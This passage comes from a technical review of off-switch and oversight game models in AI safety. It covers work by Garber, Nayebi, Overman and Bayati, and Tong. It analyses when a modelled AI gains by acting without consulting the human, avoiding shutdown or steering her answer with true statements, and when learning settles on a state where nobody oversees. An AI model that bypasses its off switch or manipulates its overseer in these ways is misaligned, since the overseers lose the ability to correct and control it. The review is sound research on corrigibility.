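The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell the human what it has seen. If it can describe its whole observation, the human knows everything it knows, and it can always defer to her without loss. In the first file game, if the AI says "this is legacy code" before asking, the pair earn 2, which is the most possible and more than the 7/4 they earn when it acts alone. Likewise, if the human can describe her whole observation to the AI, it never needs to ask.

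Garber and colleagues model this as one round of messages that both players send before they act and that carry no penalty. Having more possible messages never lowers the best payoff, but having a few can make the AI defer less. In their example, the AI has three possible observations. Without communication, it does best to ask in all three cases, and the pair's payoff is 7.5. With two possible messages, it can distinguish two of the cases for the human and act without asking in the third, which raises the payoff to 9.75. With three, it can report exactly what it observed and ask in every case again, for a payoff of 10.25. The third case can be made arbitrarily likely, so going from no communication to two possible messages could take the AI from always asking to almost never asking.

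The printed example contains a tie, because with two messages the AI could also earn 9.75 by asking in every case and sending the same message for two of its observations. Raising the payoff in one cell of the table by half breaks the tie in favour of acting at once, so the general claim still holds.

How much the human can tell the AI also matters. In another example, removing her one-bit message to the AI reduces how often it waits for her from 40 percent of cases to 20 percent. But how often it waits is a poor measure of danger here, because without the message the AI switches itself off whenever it doesn't wait, while with the message it acts without waiting in 20 percent of cases. The message raises the payoff from 1 to 1.3, but a person worried about AIs that bypass the switch would prefer the game without the message.

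### Why it can still be a safety problem

The best joint plan is defined as the one that gives the human the highest expected payoff. So if the AI acts without consulting her because that is better for her, this may not seem like a problem.

Garber and colleagues give two answers. The first is that knowing when an AI has an incentive to avoid shutdown is useful, whether or not shutdown would be good. The second is that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. They suggest reading the payoff as the function that comes closest to what she acts to maximize. Mathematical payoff functions can't express some kinds of preference, so an AI that maximizes one may do worse by her full preferences.

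For example, the user in the first file game might value being asked before anything on her computer changes. If she valued it at more than 1.5 each time, always asking would be the better plan, but an AI working from the table would not know this.

Another concern is that the AI's plan depends on the AI reading its own evidence correctly. Suppose the AI mistakes a share m of modern code for legacy code and runs it without asking. Its plan then earns 1.75 − 1.25m. Always asking earns 1 whatever m is, because the human never relies on what the AI thinks it has seen. The AI's plan does better as long as the AI misreads less than 60 percent of modern code, so the plan is very robust in this game. But if a crash loses 50 instead of 5, the AI's plan earns 1.75 − 12.5m, and always asking is better once the AI misreads more than 6 percent.

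The human can't easily notice the problem, because an AI that has misread modern code looks the same to her as one that has correctly recognized legacy code, at least until something crashes. Neth's point about trusting the AI's prior therefore also applies to trusting its observations.

It is unclear how often these effects would occur. Garber and colleagues constructed their games to show that the effects are possible, and they ask whether such cases are "natural". They study only the best joint plans, so an AI that fails to find one may behave differently.

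### Deference that does not depend on what the AI knows

Each of these effects arises because the AI works out whether asking is worth it. A designer could instead make deference an objective of its own, which no private information can outweigh. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer that adds corrigibility to an AI whatever its utility function. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses the more unusual option of making shutdown the AI's primary goal. Unless something prevented it, such an AI would cause its own shutdown, which a corrigible AI must not do.

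Nayebi replies to Garber and colleagues directly. Of his five separate rewards, described in "More than one round", deference (+1 for asking, −1 otherwise) has the most weight. Usefulness, the ordinary payoff U, has the least, and must lie between −B and B. The three in between are, in order of weight:

- Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
- Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
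- Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved afterwards.

The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower rewards together can never outweigh a higher one. In the first file game, B is 5, and if every impact counts as 1, the weights 100, 40, 30, 20 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. With legacy code, acting at once instead of asking gains 1.5 in usefulness and loses 200 in deference, so the AI asks. It would ask no matter what either player had seen or how often the human made mistakes. Nayebi's first theorem proves this for every one-round game of this kind.

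If the AI can't send messages, this guarantee lowers the pair's payoff from 7/4 to 1. Nayebi's version allows messages, and the AI picks whichever true statement leads to the best result. It would therefore normally tell the human what type of code it has, and the pair would earn 2. Truthful messages let the human use what the AI knows without letting the AI decide.

### What the one-round guarantee assumes

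The theorem's first conclusion, that the AI always asks, follows almost directly from the definition of the first reward. The rules of the game switch the AI off if the human refuses, so the theorem does not test whether an AI would obey.

The proof also assumes that some true message with no measured impact is always available. That may fail when the approved action itself has an impact, as deleting files might. Because low impact outweighs usefulness, the AI could then prefer true statements that make the human more likely to refuse, steering her answer while still deferring to it.

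Nayebi proves that an AI can defer to the human without being beneficial, and can be beneficial without deferring. If an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1 and the human approves everything, an AI that always defers does harm every time it proposes the action. To show that his AI is worth at least 0 on average, Nayebi adds two conditions from Carey and Everitt. Switching off must not be harmful on average, and the human must refuse whenever the action looks worse than switching off, given what she has seen and what the AI has told her. The people in Yan's experiment, who approved 40 percent of overreaching actions, may not have met the second condition.

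Developers would have to learn the rewards from data, so Nayebi's upper bound on the probability of unapproved actions, lies or measurable impact allows for errors in them. With the weights above, that probability is at most about 6 percent if the learned total reward is never off by more than 0.1 and the AI plans perfectly. Because deference has a weight of 100, an error of just 0.001 in the deference reward changes the total by 0.1.

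The word "never" matters because the theorem limits the largest error in any possible history, while the paper's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which are averages. Suppose the total reward is off by 100 in one history in a million and exact in all the others. The mean-squared error is only 0.01, but the theorem's bound exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. An AI could be trained to a very small average error and still be badly wrong in the rare situation where someone needs to stop it.

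### Many rounds and copies

In the extension to many rounds, any AI that the first one creates must inherit its rewards, and a number between 0 and 1 tracks how much control the humans have lost. The theorem requires an AI that gives almost no weight to the future, and its guarantees weaken quickly as the number of rounds grows.

The bound on the probability of a failure multiplies the errors by a sum that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.1, the multiplier for ten rounds is about 1.1 billion. The errors would have to be smaller than about a billionth for the bound to be informative, unless the safety margins were very large compared with the errors. The bound on lost control is weak even if no failure occurs. Over 100 rounds, it guarantees only that the probability of the meter ever passing 0.9 is at most 99.6 percent.

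The guarantee that the AI benefits people over many rounds requires every safe round to have an expected usefulness of at least B, the most that any round can yield. Even then, the guarantee holds only if there are no errors. The conditions are this strict because the proof cautiously assumes that switching off might have been worth B in every round. In the original off-switch game, switching off is worth 0, so the same argument would need only a usefulness above 0 and small enough errors. The result can probably be repaired, but as it stands it covers almost no real case.

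Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the AI's rewards. He proves that no program can determine, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also determine whether any given program will ever stop, which is known to be impossible (the halting problem). He argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The test in his proof simulates many runs and declares the AI safe if the estimated share of bad runs is below a quarter. This test would tend to pass an AI that misbehaves in one run in ten, although his definition of safe requires the probability of misbehavior to be zero.

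## The Oversight Game: several assumptions dropped at once

Most of the models so far change one assumption of the 2017 game and keep the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed several complications they had left out, including more options for the AI, a second human, and a human who is unsure what the AI plans to do. They called the effect of these on the AI's incentives an important question for future work. But they deliberately designed the game with a common payoff, as did Benavoli and colleagues.

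*The Oversight Game*, which Overman and Bayati published in October 2025, drops several assumptions at once. Asking and overseeing carry penalties, play continues through many states, and the AI's payoff can differ from the human's. The AI also has no uncertainty about what the human wants, so it lacks the reason to defer that produces the 2017 result.

### How the game works

The AI has a fixed base policy, a rule that proposes an action in every state. The AI decides whether to act on the proposal or ask, and at the same time the human decides whether to trust or oversee. The proposal goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees. If both happen, an oversight rule replaces the proposal, for example with a safer action or a shutdown. The action the AI takes determines the next state.

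Each player's value is the expected total of its own payoffs, with later ones discounted. The 2017 game is roughly the special case with a single decision, a human who always oversees, and an oversight rule that either allows the proposal or shuts the AI down. Unlike the AI in the 2017 game, the AI in the Oversight Game cannot switch itself off.

### The guarantee and its premises

In the main theorem, an AI switches from asking to acting in one state while the human's behaviour stays the same. If the switch does not lower the AI's value, it does not lower the human's either. The same holds for a series of such switches, as long as none of them lowers the AI's value.

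The first premise is that the game is a Markov potential game. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define this as a game with a single function Φ, the potential, that tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the others do not, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's value. The two values then split as follows:

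AI's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

Human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's policy

The second premise, the ask-burden condition, is that the human's separate term does not fall when the AI switches from asking to acting. The proof uses the fact that the AI's separate term does not depend on what the AI does, so if the switch raises the AI's value, it raises Φ by the same amount. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her separate term. Neither change is negative, so her value does not fall.

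Subtracting one change from the other shows that, in a potential game, the ask-burden condition holds exactly when the human gains at least as much from the switch as the AI does. Stated this way, the condition implies the theorem by itself, without any potential function.

The potential function alone would not protect the human. Suppose the AI gains 5 by not waiting for an answer, and the human loses 8 whenever the AI does not consult her, because her employer requires her to sign off. If their payoffs are otherwise the same, this is a potential game, and the AI stops asking even though she loses more than it gains. The ask-burden condition rules this case out because it requires her to gain at least as much as the AI does from not being asked. It would still rule the case out if she lost only 3. So whenever the AI gains by not asking, the condition excludes any human who would rather be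 consulted.

The potential condition is also demanding because it has to hold for every combination of policies, including ones that nobody would use. Checking each state separately is not enough, since Leonardos and colleagues construct games in which every state is a potential game but the whole is not. One sufficient condition in their paper is that every state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect which state comes next. An off switch violates the second part because its purpose is to change what happens next.

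The simplest way to satisfy both premises is to give the players identical payoffs. The theorem is then trivial, because anything that benefits the AI benefits the human equally.

### Strict shutdown in numbers

Overman and Bayati also give a case in which the payoffs differ. Here overseeing always means shutting the AI down, which is worth 0 to both players. Letting the AI carry on is worth A to the AI and H to the human. Let q be the probability that the human oversees, and c the cost to her of being asked.

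If the AI acts, the two receive A and H. If it asks, they receive (1 − q)A and (1 − q)H − c on average. Acting instead of asking therefore changes their values by

AI: qA

H: qH + c

The human gains at least as much as the AI if qH + c ≥ qA, or equivalently H ≥ A − c/q. Overman and Bayati assume H ≥ A, which is sufficient. With q = 0.25, c = 1 and A = 40, the condition is H ≥ 36.

| H, value to the human of carrying on | AI's gain from not asking | Change for the human | Does she gain at least as much? |
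|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | +16 | yes |
| 40 | 10 | +11 | yes |
| 20 | 10 | +6 | no |
| −4 | 10 | 0 | no |
| −20 | 10 | −4 | no |

In the third row the human still benefits, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the last row, the AI gains 10 by not asking and the human loses 4. If she always oversaw, the AI would gain 40 by not asking and she would lose 19.

In this version, the AI learns nothing new about the action from the human's choice to oversee, so that choice affects it the same way as the lightning in the first section. Whenever A and q are positive, the AI does better by acting. It gains from asking only if A is negative, meaning it would prefer to be shut down.

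Presenting strict shutdown as a potential game with different payoffs also has a problem. Overman and Bayati calculate that the human's separate term rises by q(H − A) + c when the AI stops asking. By definition, that term cannot depend on the human's own policy, but q is her policy. For a state that occurs only once, the expression does not depend on q only if H equals A, which leaves the cost of being asked as the only difference between the payoffs. The comparison of gains above still holds, because it does not use a potential function. Leonardos and colleagues define a weighted version of potential games that would let H and A differ in scale but not in sign.

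### When the payoffs nearly agree

Two further results allow for imperfect agreement. If the AI's and the human's values never differ by more than δ, then any switch to acting that gains the AI more than 2δ also benefits the human. With δ = 5, the AI has to gain more than 10. In Carey's sign-error game, the harmful job is worth 54 to the faulty AI and −50 to the human, a difference of 104, so the result would apply only if the AI gained more than 208 from acting. It never expects to gain that much.

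The other result assumes that each player's payoff in every step is a shared amount plus a private amount of at most κ in size. A switch that benefits the AI then lowers the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 200. The true loss may be far smaller, but small disagreements in each step can add up to a large loss over a long run.

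### An equilibrium without oversight

For most of their other results, Overman and Bayati give both players the same payoff. It consists of three penalties: one if the AI carries out an unsafe action, one if it asks and one if the human oversees. The designer doesn't need to know what the base policy was trained to achieve, but must specify which actions are unsafe in each state. The 2017 game doesn't require this.

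If some pair of policies is completely safe, then the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium, provided that neither player considers a change that would make the pair unsafe. If each correction also reduces performance on the original task by at most a small amount ε compared with the base policy, the total loss on that task is at most ε/(1 − γ). For an off switch, this bound applies only where shutting down is close to the best option.

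An equilibrium can also be unsafe. Take a decision at which acting alone has an 80 percent chance of losing 40, overseeing prevents the loss, and asking and overseeing cost 3 each. Both players receive these payoffs on average:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | −32 | −35 |
| AI asks | −35 | −6 |

The outcome is by far the best when the AI asks and the human oversees. But if the human always trusts, asking only makes the outcome worse, and if the AI never asks, overseeing does too. So when the AI never asks and the human always trusts, neither player can improve on −32 by changing alone.

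This matters because the players learn by independent policy gradient, in which each player repeatedly makes small changes to its own policy that raise its own expected value. Leonardos and colleagues prove that in a Markov potential game this leads to an approximate equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. In the example, the AI has reason to ask only if the human oversees more than 3/32 of the time (about 9 percent), and the human has reason to oversee only if the AI asks at least that often. If both rates start below that, learning drives them towards zero.

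The main theorem holds at every step of that decline. If the human hardly ever oversees, both players do better when the AI stops asking. The theorem compares acting with asking the human, given how she currently behaves, and does not guarantee that she is paying enough attention.

A larger penalty does not remove the bad equilibrium, because neither player can avoid the penalty on its own. Overman and Bayati prove that a large enough penalty makes every best joint policy safe, but they assume that every unsafe policy causes a violation with at least some fixed probability. Players who can randomize freely may break this assumption, for example by skipping a necessary question one time in a million.

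The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* gives the familiar motivation that an AI which asks too often will stop getting useful responses. The costs in the game discourage unnecessary questions, but they are fixed, and the oversight rule works equally well however many questions the AI has already asked.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, an AI had to cross a 10-by-12 grid. Overman and Bayati trained its base policy on a map without lava, then added lava at three places on its route. If the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw, the AI took a random safe step. This represents a human who can recognize danger but does not know the best way around it. The penalty was 50 for touching lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

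The two players trained for 5,000 iterations. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within the first 2,500, and both players' rates of intervention fell from about 50 percent to 28 percent. In a variant, only the AI received a penalty of 0.05 for each question, and only the human received a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing. Violations still fell to zero, with the AI asking in about 40 percent of steps and the human overseeing in about 32 percent.

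The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small map of steps, usually with two or three risky decisions. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give the guests at tonight's party access to a smart lock. The assistant might give access to the wrong people, or never end the access because the user didn't say when it should end.

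Two separately trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. They trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on the other 30. The average test reward over ten runs rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4 percent of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8 percent. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 percent.

Selective oversight has the highest payoff in the smart-lock scenario. Never asking earns −32 on average, and always asking earns about −18. Overman and Bayati give about 21 for asking only at the two risky decisions, but this seems to leave out the costs of asking and overseeing. Including them, as the other totals do, gives between 10 and 13, which is still clearly the highest.

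These results are good evidence that two models can learn from written descriptions when to coordinate, but much weaker evidence about oversight by people. Whenever the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw, the result was a safe step, so the human could not make a wrong correction. The high starting rates also kept the players well away from the bad equilibrium. The AI and the human shared the penalty for harm in every experiment, including the variant with separate costs, so no experiment tested an AI that wanted an outcome the human did not.

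### Private information on both sides

In the Oversight Game, neither player has relevant private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same choices but gives both players private information. The human knows her own preferences, and the AI knows how good its proposal is. Both receive the same payoff. The game is a contextual bandit, which means that each round brings a new situation that earlier actions did not affect. This makes the game easier to solve.

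Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the operator on the floor cannot tell. For an operator who cares about accidents, the retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 on average if it is damaged. She puts the chance of damage at 30 percent. The robot assigns equal probability to her being this kind of operator and to her being one who would never want to stop the retrieval. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

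Suppose the shelf is damaged and the operator infers nothing from the robot's asking. She estimates that the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot can predict this, so it acts without asking and saves the 100.

The pair can do better if both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. When the robot asks, the operator then knows the shelf is damaged and stops the retrieval. This gains an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 when the shelf is damaged, or 96 across sound and damaged shelves.

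The joint plan is worthwhile if the chance that the operator cares about accidents exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent, however rare damaged shelves are. An operator who doesn't treat a question as evidence of damage oversees only if she puts the chance of damage above 430/1270, or about 34 percent. Tong calls the region between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm. This region includes every robot with a good safety record, because an operator who trusts the robot will not stop it when it has something to warn her about.

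The failure also depends on the fact that the robot, like the AI in the Oversight Game, cannot decline its own proposal. With the damaged shelf, going ahead is worth −420 plus half of the retrieval's value to the other kind of operator. If that value is below 840, the robot would do better to switch itself off for the round if it could, and the harm would then not occur even if the operator misunderstood every question.

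### Learning from accidents or from questions

An operator who ignores the meaning of questions can still learn from what happens over repeated rounds. In the warehouse, one hazardous retrieval is enough, because every possible result raises her estimate of the danger above 34 percent. Learning this way has an expected cost of 840.

Subtler hazards take longer to detect. Tong derives bounds on the average number of rounds from how well each observation distinguishes a hazardous proposal from a safe one. Suppose a hazard raises the rate of visible incidents from 5 to 10 percent, and the operator initially puts the chance of a hazard at 5 percent. If her threshold is still 34 percent, she starts to oversee after an average of between 110 and 144 rounds.

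The robot can speed this up by asking whenever it knows of a hazard, even though she will ignore the first question. Tong assumes that she takes the question into account from the next round on. This plan beats acting in every round if the chance that she cares about accidents exceeds the one-round threshold divided by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises from about 12 to 13 percent.

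Tong proves every result and runs no simulations. The best plan over many rounds remains unknown, as do the effects of correlated beliefs and of actions that change later situations.

### Weaker assumptions or different ones

The table compares what the main results of the three games require.

| Assumption | 2017 game | Oversight Game | Contextual-bandit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct human judgement | Required | Not required for the main theorem, which takes her behaviour as given | She chooses the best correction given her beliefs, which may ignore what a question implies |
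| Free questions | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| One round | Required | Dropped | Partly dropped; the exact solutions cover one round |
| Bayesian expected-utility maximization | Required | The AI maximizes its value but has no hidden preferences to learn | Required, except that the human may ignore the meaning of a question |
| A correct model | Required | The premises must hold for the players' actual payoffs | Both players need the right probabilities and payoffs |
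| A human who knows all the AI knows | Required | Required | Dropped |
| Common payoff | Required | Replaced by the potential and ask-burden conditions | Required |

Including costs and repetition makes the Oversight Game more general. Its premises about payoffs are also logically weaker than assuming a common payoff, because players with identical payoffs always satisfy them and some players with different payoffs do too. But the premises let payoffs differ in only one direction, since the human may gain more than the AI does when it stops asking, but not less. The ask-burden condition is therefore false when the AI would gain by carrying on and the human would lose, which is when people most need an off switch.

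The first theorem of the 2017 game gives conditions under which an AI will defer, while the Oversight Game's main theorem gives conditions under which an AI that stops deferring does no harm. The Oversight Game's result can therefore support letting an AI act alone, but only for someone who already knows how the AI's gains compare with the human's. Training both players on the same reward does not provide that knowledge, since a trained AI may not value what its designers rewarded.

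Tong's game relaxes the assumption about what the human knows but still has the human and the robot share one payoff in full. The remedy for avoidable harm depends on that shared payoff. Suppose the robot cares only about speed and values a quick retrieval at 100 whether or not the shelf is sound. It would then have no reason to ask the operator, even if she would understand the question perfectly, and she could not stop a retrieval that it started without asking.
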